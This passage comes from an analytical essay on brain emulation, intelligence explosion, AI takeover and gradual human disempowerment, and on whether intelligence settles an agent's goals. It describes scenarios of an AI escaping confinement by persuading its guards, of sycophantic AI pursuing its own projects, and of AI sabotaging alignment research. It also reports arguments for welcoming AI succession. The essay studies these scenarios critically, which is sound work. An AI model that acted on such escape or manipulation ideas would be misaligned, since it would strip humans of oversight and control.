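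The summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* says that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, could arrive within the decade, and that such a project would probably cost at most a few hundred million dollars. Schons, who led the report, expects a good emulation of such a brain in three to eight years, of a mouse brain in the 2030s and of a human brain by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human brain could take 20 to 50 years longer.

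Other neuroscientists expect a much longer wait. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them in *What are memories made of*. The median predicted dates for emulation were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for humans. Respondents put the chance that a preserved brain's structure would be enough to create an emulation at about 40%. Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, so the sample may be unrepresentative. But Schons's dates come from conversations with experts and from technological trends, and nobody has yet completed an emulation of even a worm.

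### The price of a wiring map

The first connectome, of the worm, appeared in 1986 and cost about $16,500 per neuron. Schons puts the figure for small organisms such as flies at about $100 today. For rodents, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron, because checking one mouse neuron can take more than 40 hours. The report's summary projects a fall towards $1 by 2030. Multiplying by about 70 million neurons for a mouse and 86 billion for a human gives the cost of a whole map:

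| Cost per neuron | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | $700,000 | $860 million |

The summary assumes a budget of $1 billion to map a mouse brain and $100 billion to map a human one. Staying within those budgets would require a cost of about $14 per neuron for the mouse and $1.16 for the human. The mouse target may be close. Google's PATHFINDER software cuts the proofreading people must do about eightyfold, which would reduce a proofreading cost of $1,000 per neuron to $12.50, although imaging costs extra. Schons expects the first mouse map to cost a few hundred million dollars once proofreading is largely automatic, and the first human map about $100 billion.

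The outlook for human brains is better in the 2026 analysis, which estimates that faster light microscopes could cut the cost of scanning one to about $4 billion. However, nobody has yet combined such microscopes with the tissue preparation they would need. All these figures cover only the wiring, not the recordings or the learning rules.

### Hanson's economy of copies

If emulations became cheap, they would transform the labour market. Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who has become an emulation and is deciding whether to copy herself. The copy would have to borrow money for a computer, but she might agree if it could repay the loan and still find life worth living. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Every copy competes for legal work, so wages fall until no lawyer willing to be copied thinks another copy worthwhile. A few willing lawyers are enough to cause this, and a large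 share of contract lawyers could end up as copies of one person.

Hanson later gave a formula for the wage, which Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans* quotes. Leaving out a small premium needed to attract competitors, it is

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies).

Suppose hardware for one emulation costs $10,000 a year and training a lawyer costs $1 million, which must be recovered within a year. A single copy would have to earn $1,010,000, each of a hundred copies $20,000, and each of a million copies $10,001. The most-copied lawyer can charge the least, which leaves little room for the second-best. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job.

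People who stayed biological would lose most of their wages but could still do well, because total wealth would grow very quickly. In *The Age of Em*, a later book about emulations ("ems"), Hanson suggests the world economy might double every few weeks. Anyone who owned shares or had lent money to emulations would profit, while anyone who had only their labour to sell would need help. Hanson therefore advised people to diversify their savings, and thought governments should tax emulations to compensate the losers if voters insisted on action.

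The argument depends on cheap hardware, which does not exist yet. In 1994, Hanson gave 10¹⁵ operations per second as an example of what an emulation might need. Zanichelli and colleagues now put it at roughly 10¹⁹, ten thousand times more. The 2026 analysis estimates that one emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Even at five times human speed, an hour of thought would cost $4,000 to $16,000. If computing costs halved every two years, the lower figure would take about thirteen years to reach $40, and until then almost any human lawyer would be cheaper.

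### Shulman's superorganisms

In Hanson's scenario, the copies compete with one another. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that they would do better working together as a superorganism, which he defines as a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

The simplest advantage comes from choosing when to copy an emulation. People work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. A superorganism could save an emulation's state at its best, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times over. The superorganism could also try different teaching methods or software changes on thousands of copies, keep the most successful and delete the rest. Most changes to the software would probably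 cause impairment or mental illness, so these experiments would be grim for the copies.

Shulman expects some people to accept being deleted, though an ordinary person would object. In a survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. A person with that view might regard deletion as losing the memory of one afternoon. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts the risk of death. A few such people might be enough for superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market, because the most productive groups could undercut everyone else.

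The political advantage may be even greater. Copies made from one saved state start with the same loyalties, and a superorganism could replace them before experience changed those loyalties. It could staff an army, a civil service and a police force with billions of copies that all wanted the same thing. It could also take risks that other societies would not. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a first strike but certain to lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace the lost copies once it had rebuilt the hardware.

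Shulman concludes that superorganisms would make a singleton easier to form. The result could be permanent tyranny or lasting peace. Peace could last because rival superorganisms could send joint inspection teams into each other's territory and reset the inspectors regularly so they took no secrets home.

The weakest part of the argument is consent. A copy that agreed to be deleted might change its mind hours later, and Shulman relies on careful testing and short lives to prevent this. Even if he is right, these advantages only help emulations compete with humans and with less cooperative emulations. They would not help emulations overtake AI, because developers can copy, save and reset an AI in the same way.

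### Would emulations arrive in time?

Hanson assumed that designing AI would be harder than porting a brain to a computer. Like Vinge in his case for amplification, he underrated how much developers can achieve by training systems they don't fully understand. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, which is later than Ege Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the wait much, because many steps involve handling tissue and take as long as the chemistry requires.

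Emulation research might also speed up AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear implant research could. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, argues that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build an AI that learns as the brain does, and that somebody probably would. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful* adds that researchers will be able to copy some of the brain's abilities long before they can copy a whole person. Filling the gaps with machine learning would produce a more capable but less human system. The Allen Institute, a research organisation that contributed to the 2025 report, lists AI based on human brain functions among the possible benefits of emulation.

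Hanson's comparison with porting suggests a way round this, since a team that copied a brain without understanding it would have little to leak. A reply to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful* calls that approach totally impractical. It points out that even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time if it has to simulate every transistor. Engineers have to know which details they can leave out, and for a brain, that knowledge is what an AI developer would want. Byrnes sees one way to make the race close, which is for scientists to have stored a complete human connectome by the time they understand the brain. Emulation might then follow soon after brain-like AI, or with secrecy and luck even arrive a few years before it.

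AI could also do the remaining research. The 2026 analysis estimates how long this would take if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) arrived tomorrow. Working out the learning rules would take 3 to 12 months, partly because neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature. Testing the method on a mouse would take 2 to 4 months, and scanning and reconstructing a human brain another 2 to 4. The steps mostly have to be done in sequence, so the total is 7 to 20 months. These estimates are rough, and the author used an AI model extensively to produce them, but the delays come from biology and would be hard to avoid.

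If AI's ability doubled every four months, it would grow 3- to 32-fold in that time. The first emulations would then be competing with AI that was far ahead and, according to the analysis, orders of magnitude cheaper for the same amount of thinking. The analysis concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with AI at intellectual work. They could still matter if governments agreed to halt AI development worldwide and kept to the agreement until emulations were ready. Without such a halt, even if early advanced AI delivered emulations, as Shulman hoped, they might make little difference to who leads.

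### Would it be a human victory?

If emulations did take the lead, people would disagree about whether humans had won. Hanson describes his scenario as one in which robots dominate the world. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), replies that biological humans would have a great life in it, and that emulations would dominate them no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. According to Econlib, both men expect the few remaining biological humans to stay rich while vast numbers of emulations earn just enough to exist. Caplan is asking how people like us would fare, while Hanson counts the emulations as our descendants too.

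Caplan's comparison holds only if emulations respect property rights. Hanson expected them to, because groups within a well-integrated society rarely manage to organise a revolt. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, he says, but they don't, partly because they can't be sure who would be next. Shulman's superorganisms weaken this argument, because billions of copies with the same loyalties could organise far more easily than short people can.

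Calling the emulations human would also leave open whether they would have any experiences, which neuroscientists and philosophers dispute. *Biostasis*, a review of research on preserving people for possible revival, reports that some think reproducing how the brain's parts process information would be enough, while others think the hardware would have to work physically like a brain. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they may not be copies of any particular person.

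Even if each emulation were the same person as its original, the winners would be a few dozen people. Most families would be, in Hanson's words, "rich but marginalized". Editing would make the copies less like the originals, and Shulman warns that competition could leave a population with "quite inhuman values". It would be odd to call that a victory for humanity just because the software began as a scan of somebody's brain. A better test is whether people in general still had a say in what happened and whether the copies still cared about them.

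On that test, much would depend on who was copied first. Hanson expects investors to look for capable people who will work for very little and don't much mind being deleted. Shulman would rather select, test and train the first emulations for benevolence, but the investors' candidates would be cheaper in a competitive market.

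## Does being the most intelligent mean controlling the future?

Vinge's comparison of people with rabbits moves in one step from the claim that machines will be more intelligent than humans to the claim that humans will no longer be in charge. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Intelligence explodes, so that some agents soon become far more intelligent than any human alive today.
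2. Those agents are not ordinary humans.
3. Greater intelligence gives them greater power.
4. They use that power without regard to humans.

If all four premises are true, ordinary humans lose control of the future. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only about 41% (0.8⁴). But humans could also lose control without an intelligence explosion or a hostile machine.

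### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the first premise. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave people as far behind as people have left mice.

He wants strong evidence for such growth, because rapid growth usually levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous model from 1960 it reached infinity by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

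Research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up with Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware capacity about every two years, only by using far more money and labour. Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same problem, because easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research.

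A single bottleneck could also slow everything down, just as the slower human work limits how fast a team of humans and AI can finish a job. Mines, power stations and chip factories take time to build, and the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad argues that extra computing power adds less intelligence than people tend to assume. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it is hard to believe that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

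### Does the next step get easier or harder?

Thorstad's main targets include a model from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In this model, intelligence, *I*, grows at a rate equal to the design effort divided by the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose that humans contribute a constant effort of 1 and the AI adds an effort equal to its own intelligence, which starts at 1. Bostrom assumes that difficulty falls as intelligence rises, in proportion to 1/*I*. The growth rate is then

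d*I*/d*t* = *a* × *I* × (1 + *I*),

where *a* is the value at which human effort alone would double the AI's intelligence every 18 months. With the AI's help, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months.

These results depend almost entirely on the assumption about difficulty. The second and third rows below change only that assumption.

| Difficulty of the next improvement | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
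|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* (Bostrom) | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| Stays at 1 | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| Rises as *I* | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

The first doubling takes roughly a year in every row, so early progress is poor evidence of how the process will go later. Thorstad raises this objection to Chalmers, who argues that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems. Chalmers's example is Alan Turing, whose abilities differed fairly little from an average person's, yet he designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of the field, when easy discoveries were plentiful.

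Bostrom's evidence for falling difficulty is that computers doubled in capacity about every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But research productivity fell eighteenfold, so the effort was far from constant.

### How far the progress of 2026 answers Thorstad

Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth, and wrote that nobody had. The length of tasks AIs can complete, which METR measures, is now a good candidate. He also pointed out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. With a doubling every four months, it would take forty months. An AI that can complete tasks a thousand times longer isn't necessarily a thousand times more intelligent, as Hutter's warning about scales implies. But how much work a machine can finish alone is a fairly direct measure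 of whether it could replace people.

Recent progress only partly answers the objection that discoveries get harder. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress is about twice its historical rate, AI labour has lately more than made up for any increase in difficulty. But this estimate covers one company over a short period. Moore's law held steady for decades even as research productivity fell, because spending rose to compensate. The objection about bottlenecks still stands, since Davidson warns that a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow the whole feedback loop.

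Thorstad's advice to treat an intelligence explosion as very unlikely was therefore easier to defend in 2022 than it is now, although nobody has yet observed the sustained acceleration that an explosion requires.

Even if Thorstad is right, humans may not stay in control. In the middle row of the table, growth is only exponential, but the AI is still a thousand times more intelligent within fourteen years. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not prevent research from going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His objections are a good reason to expect more time to respond, but they only weakly support the idea that humans will stay ahead.

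### Chalmers's four outcomes

Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for humans in a world with superhuman AI. In *extinction*, no humans remain. In *isolation*, humans survive but have little or no contact with the AI, perhaps because one side lives in its own virtual world. In *inferiority*, humans and AI interact in a shared world, with humans as the lesser party. In *integration*, humans become superintelligent themselves.

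Chalmers prefers integration, the only option in which ordinary humans are not left behind. He thinks isolation would cut people off from progress elsewhere, and that inferiority may not work because the machines would be so much faster. He would rather be an AI's peer than live under one whose greatest value was human happiness.

Integration would probably mean giving up biology in the end. Chalmers describes how this might happen gradually. A tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it, takes its place and moves on to the next, until no neurons are left.

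He allows that people might be enhanced before superhuman AI arrives, or afterwards with its help. The second now looks much more likely, because implants, gene editing and emulation are not on course to produce superhuman intelligence before AI does. Integration would then depend on whether the AI's goals included helping people, or whether people could still direct it to help.

### From intelligence to power

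Humans dominate stronger and faster animals, which is the usual evidence that intelligence gives power. But the most intelligent people rarely rule human societies. Power also depends on money, weapons, allies and official positions, and a brilliant prisoner may stay in prison for life. Thorstad complains that believers in the singularity credit very intelligent machines with "godlike powers" without explaining where these would come from.

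An AI might gain power through access to people. Chalmers considers running early AI inside a sealed virtual world, which he calls a "leakproof singularity", and concludes that the seal can't be perfect. An AI is useless to people who never observe it, and once they do, it can influence them. For example, it could promise to cure diseases if they let it out. The designers would also have to keep information about humans from getting in, because a superintelligence that had read human texts could work out how to persuade its guards.

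Instead of confining AI, developers train it on enormous amounts of human writing and then connect it to the internet. Chalmers thinks confinement might still give people some time to study early systems, but that a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed.

Another source of power is physical. Hutter distinguishes two kinds of explosion. In an *inward* explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an increasingly powerful computer, until it reaches the limit of what matter can compute. People outside could record the process and replay it slowly, but they would fall further behind. Eventually they might not recognise the process as intelligence, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. This would be the isolation Chalmers describes, and Hutter regards it as interesting rather than threatening.

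In an *outward* explosion, more and more matter becomes computers. Humans then have to compete for resources with something more capable, and Hutter thinks their only option would probably be to flee. Fleeing might work for a while, but in theory the expansion could approach the speed of light, and then nobody could outrun it.

Growth is currently both inward and outward, since companies are building faster computers and more of them. Hutter expects outside constraints to determine the balance. For example, a legal limit on the land and electricity data centres may use would push growth inward.

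An outward explosion could be fatal to humans even if the machines weren't hostile to them. Chalmers says we can't expect humans to survive in the long run alongside an AI that values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence. The fourth premise therefore requires only that the AI be indifferent to humans and want more resources. The claim that it would want more resources needs a separate argument.

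### Losing control without a takeover

Humans could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures mostly serve human interests. They call this "alignment", the word AI researchers use for making an AI system do what people want. People maintain it partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it depends even more on these systems needing human work and thought to run, which is easy to overlook because they always have.

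In the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Workers spend what they earn, so companies make what workers want. If AI does the work, people lose the wages that give companies this incentive. Companies that require close human oversight will lose business to companies that don't. The change could start before AI is fully capable, because people have little reason to learn a skill they expect a machine to take over.

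Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less answerable to them. AI could put every government in this position, and automated police and armies could make revolt hopeless.

Culture has also had a safeguard, because an ideology that destroyed its followers would lose the people who spread it. AI systems could keep spreading it without them. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless example of culture spread by machines in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Stories about Sydney entered later models' training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

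These systems can corrupt each other instead of correcting each other. Companies that profit from replacing people can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Even a sensible remedy can move the problem somewhere else. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people stop depending on the job market and start depending on a state that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while having less and less say in what happens. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Ordinary buying and selling would then produce something like Hutter's outward explosion.

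The oil states are the best historical evidence for this argument. They suggest that governments tend to neglect citizens they don't need, but not that the rulers lose power too.

### Would the owners stay in charge?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay in reply, emphasizes this gap. It accepts that people will stop earning wages, but argues that the income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. AI could invest the money for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies might push those wages down to subsistence, as in Hanson's economy of emulations, and governments could tax whatever was left. Competition wouldn't force anyone to let an AI own property, because an owner can let AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits.

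The essay applies the same reasoning to politics. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If AI told them truthfully that they were about to lose power, they would have strong reason to prevent it, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The more likely danger is that they keep their power while everyone else loses theirs. The essay's guess is that well-aligned AI disempowering all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

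It also argues that handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily a loss. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a wiser adviser that was truly on their side could give them more control over their lives.

This is little comfort to most people, who don't own enough to live on. Even for the rich, property is only as secure as the state that enforces their right to it. People who lose their savings today can usually go back to work, but after full automation they couldn't.

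Rulers can also keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how the money is spent. But English kings knew they were losing power. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and his son James II was driven into exile. This suggests that rulers fight to keep control but can lose it even when they see the loss coming.

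*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* then builds the strongest version of the argument it criticises. In this scenario, about twenty AI companies and several rival powers compete, using AI that doesn't seek power but subtly flatters its users and sometimes pursues its own projects. Those who hand the most over to AI get ahead, and people adopt beliefs that excuse this, such as that they have no right to judge an AI that wants to make paper clips. Those who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority.

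For this to happen, AI would have to stay slightly misaligned for years. The essay argues that this is unlikely because millions of AI researchers would be working on the problem by then. Either they would solve it, or they would be secretly sabotaging the work, which would make this an ordinary takeover. This argument is plausible if someone wants the flaw fixed. But an AI that flatters its users may be what sells, in which case its makers would have little reason to change it.

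### Keeping machines under the law

Law might protect people even from machines that don't share their aims. Hanson has argued that it matters more for AI to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers replies that an AI much more powerful than people would have little incentive to obey their laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

One response is to give AIs legal rights and property, so that they have something to lose if the law breaks down. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses granting autonomy to AI agents that ask for it, with the long-term aim that they own themselves and sign contracts. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a possible result, "peaceful human disempowerment", in which humans lose much of their relative wealth and influence but keep their rights and live alongside AI without violence. But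 AIs that own property can also grow rich, so this plan gives up the human monopoly on ownership that *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* relies on.

The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed a much stricter arrangement in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994). He expected robots to surpass humans by about the middle of this century and companies to run without human staff. Taxes on these companies would fund a pension for everyone, and the retirement age would gradually fall "towards birth". Only humans could vote. The companies' software would have the law built in, so that they would not want to cheat, and law-abiding companies would join forces against any that went wrong.

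People could improve themselves within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up their legal status as a human and leave Earth, with a severance payment to start a home in space.

The problem with this plan is that human law would not govern space. Moravec expects the emigrants there, whom he calls "Exes", to redesign themselves freely, as would company divisions whose parent firms have failed. They would pay no taxes and answer to no voters, and he thinks they would develop faster than Earth's "tame economy". He suggests that Earth's companies could defend the planet, but they might be badly outmatched.

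### The case for welcoming a successor

Moravec wrote that in this future humanity might be said to have produced "a worthy successor". In *Robot* (Moravec, 1999), he called intelligent machines the "children of our minds". But according to The Futurist (1999), he also thought that people might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or pets.

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, also argues that people should welcome their successors. He told Patel in 2025 that succession to AI or augmented humans is inevitable, for four reasons. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions. They won't stop at the human level. And over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

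Sutton asserts the last step, that intelligence gives power, without explaining how it does. The first step also needs more support, because people can restrain a technology without a world government if the few countries able to develop it agree to.

He welcomes succession for separate reasons. He sees it as a major transition in the history of the universe, from things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to things that minds design. He thinks people can choose to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be feared. He also says people should not feel entitled to control the future, because humanity's record is poor and most people have little influence over events anyway.

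Patel accepted all four steps but didn't share Sutton's calm about them. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would feel comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were family. He said that a Russian who disliked the tsar could still ask what kind of change the revolutionaries had in mind, and that parents try to give their children good values even though they don't plan their careers in detail. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but said that parents can still teach their children to be honest, for example. Sutton then suggested that any change should be voluntary, not imposed.

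This suggestion is hard to reconcile with Sutton's views elsewhere. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes an essay in which Sutton compares controlling AI to wanting a button that turns off a misbehaving child. When the writer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA". Few people would choose that outcome, and humanity can matter even if its DNA isn't sacred.

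Other critics reject the whole idea. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, objected that AI could be "just a tool for us". *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the idea appeals to people because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and seeing humanity's replacement as heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. This may explain the idea's appeal, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

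Torres (2026) thinks the debate is too narrow in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*. Many people in Silicon Valley who reject replacement by AI still want posthumans to replace the present species, as long as those posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. For people who would rather stay as they are, it may not matter much whether AI or posthumans replace them.

### How much depends on decisions

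Some people who build AI think rule by AI is inevitable, though they don't welcome it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who said that he would prefer another outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and that nobody could now stop it.

Chalmers's argument for superintelligence leaves open the possibility that people will decide not to develop it. Hutter thought such a decision was the most likely thing to prevent a singularity, but still not very likely, because market forces are so hard to resist.

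Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for including every feedback that makes things worse and leaving out those that might slow the process, such as protest and political conflict. Expectations alone can change events. A rumour that a bank is failing can ruin a sound bank, and the belief that superintelligence is near could likewise cause upheaval before it exists. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't. This is a serious problem for a company or country acting alone, but much less so if the main competitors are all bound by the same rules.

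Some people in the industry have asked for such rules. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* letting governments block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

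If METR's task lengths kept doubling every four months, such a wait would last half to three-quarters of one doubling period. It would allow some time for testing at each step, but a government that wanted to keep humans in control for decades would have to do much more.

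## Does greater intelligence, or a human origin, settle what an agent wants?

What superintelligent agents want would determine whether they look after people, ignore them or get rid of them. Some people expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to recognise which goals are worth having. Others expect an agent that began as a human to keep wanting what humans want.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligence does not settle what an agent wants. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, a brilliant agent could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

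Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and this skill can serve any end. A chess program that looks for the moves most likely to win could look for the moves most likely to lose after a small change to its scoring. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) conclude in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that a highly intelligent agent would use its intelligence to reach its goals, not to discover that they are pointless, so good goals would not emerge automatically as a system got smarter.

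Bostrom suspects that people resist this idea because the minds they know are so alike. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were very similar compared with the range of possible minds. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring, because it would have evolved, whereas an AI need not care about any of these.

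The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis doesn't predict which agents people are likely to build or imply that designers can install any goal they like. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI that only wanted to calculate the decimals of pi than one with human values. Agents can still be predictable if the thesis is true. Someone who knows what a competent designer intended, or which human an emulation came from, has some evidence about the agent's goals. Agents with very different final goals may also share some instrumental goals.

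### Possible minds and likely ones

In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) argues that Bostrom's thesis is mostly beside the point, because something can be possible in principle but extremely unlikely. For example, thermodynamics allows a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken that admires Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about this. Goertzel also doubts that minds fall into neat "levels" of intelligence, since some kinds of intelligence may suit some goals much better than others.

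His main objection is that nobody will pick an AI at random from all possible minds. People will build it, teach it and work with it, and later versions will develop from there. This is a good point. Almost every printed book is readable, even though almost every possible string of letters is gibberish, because authors don't choose letters at random.

*Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* proposes a "Value Learning Thesis", which holds that an AI will probably adopt human values genuinely if people teach it those values through interaction and experience while its intelligence rises towards the human level.

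Today's language models learn from human writing, which seems to support this case. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. He adds that an intelligence without such values would be overwhelmed by possibilities because it could not tell which facts and actions were relevant. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites a related observation by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that language models show a consistently high degree of moral understanding, which makes them much less prone to exploit a badly specified goal.

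Heylighen is right that an agent needs some way to decide what is relevant, but that standard need not be human. A chess program ignores most lines of play because they look bad for its position. A model that has learned human values from text has also learned about cruelty and fraud, not just kindness. Like a con artist, it could predict what a kind person would do without wanting to do it.

Goertzel's objection therefore limits what the orthogonality thesis can prove but doesn't refute it. The thesis shows that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals, but it can't show that a dangerous AI is likely, and Goertzel is right to complain when people argue as if it could. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise notes that training a very capable system doesn't ensure that it will value human welfare or the moral good. Any reassurance has to come from evidence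 that teaching an AI good goals works. Goertzel himself largely agrees that an AI free to modify itself would probably drift away from its original goals.

### Could reason lead to morality?

Some philosophers challenge this more directly because they think some goals are irrational. Chalmers contrasts two traditions. On David Hume's view, a perfectly rational agent could value anything. Reason tells it only how to get what it wants. On Immanuel Kant's view, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational agent would be moral. If Kant is right, and if intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion should also produce a "morality explosion".

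A later system might reject the values its makers gave it because it found them irrational. Its makers would then have less control over what it wanted, though its values might be better than theirs.

Chalmers leans towards Hume's view that an agent's values are separate from its reasoning, but he isn't certain. He notes that an agent may be intelligent without having the kind of rationality Kant had in mind, which may have morality built into it. He also points out that nobody has shown that all AIs, or even humans, keep their values and reasoning separate.

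Bostrom replies that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and believing an act is immoral by itself gives an agent some motive to avoid it. The agent might have a stronger desire to do it, or it might be excellent at planning but never form the belief.

The standard example of an irrational goal comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Bostrom answers that such a man could still be a superb planner. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks he would plan less well, and illustrates this with Hortense, a patient borrowed from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she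 has to hire thugs to drag her there.

Hortense's goals seem to defeat themselves because they change twice a week. An agent that always wants paper clips does not have this problem. Petersen also cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who observed that a thoroughly consistent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering. Requiring consistency rules out goals that conflict with themselves, but it still allows many terrible ones.

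Petersen then makes a more ambitious argument. Even "make as many paper clips as possible" is too vague to program, because it leaves open whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they snap in use. Programmers can't answer every such question beforehand, so the agent must learn what its goal is. It can't do this by checking the goal against a deeper one, because the deeper one would then be its real final goal. Petersen suggests that it would look for coherence instead, adjusting its beliefs and goals until they fit together.

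A coherent plan depends on the agent's future selves carrying it out. Software that copies and rewrites itself has no sharp line between its future selves and its successors, or between its past selves and its predecessors. The agent's human designers are among its predecessors, so it should consider what they wanted, and then what other people want, since other people's goals are connected with the designers'. Petersen argues that finding a goal that fits with everybody's goals is much the same as ethical reasoning.

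The argument moves from knowing a predecessor's wishes to sharing them, and that step is doubtful. Children often know exactly what their parents hoped for and choose something else, without being incoherent. Petersen also admits that the argument fails for simple goals that need no learning, such as making clips of one exact alloy, shape and size. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, and he was deliberately arguing the optimistic side.

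### Would understanding suffering be enough?

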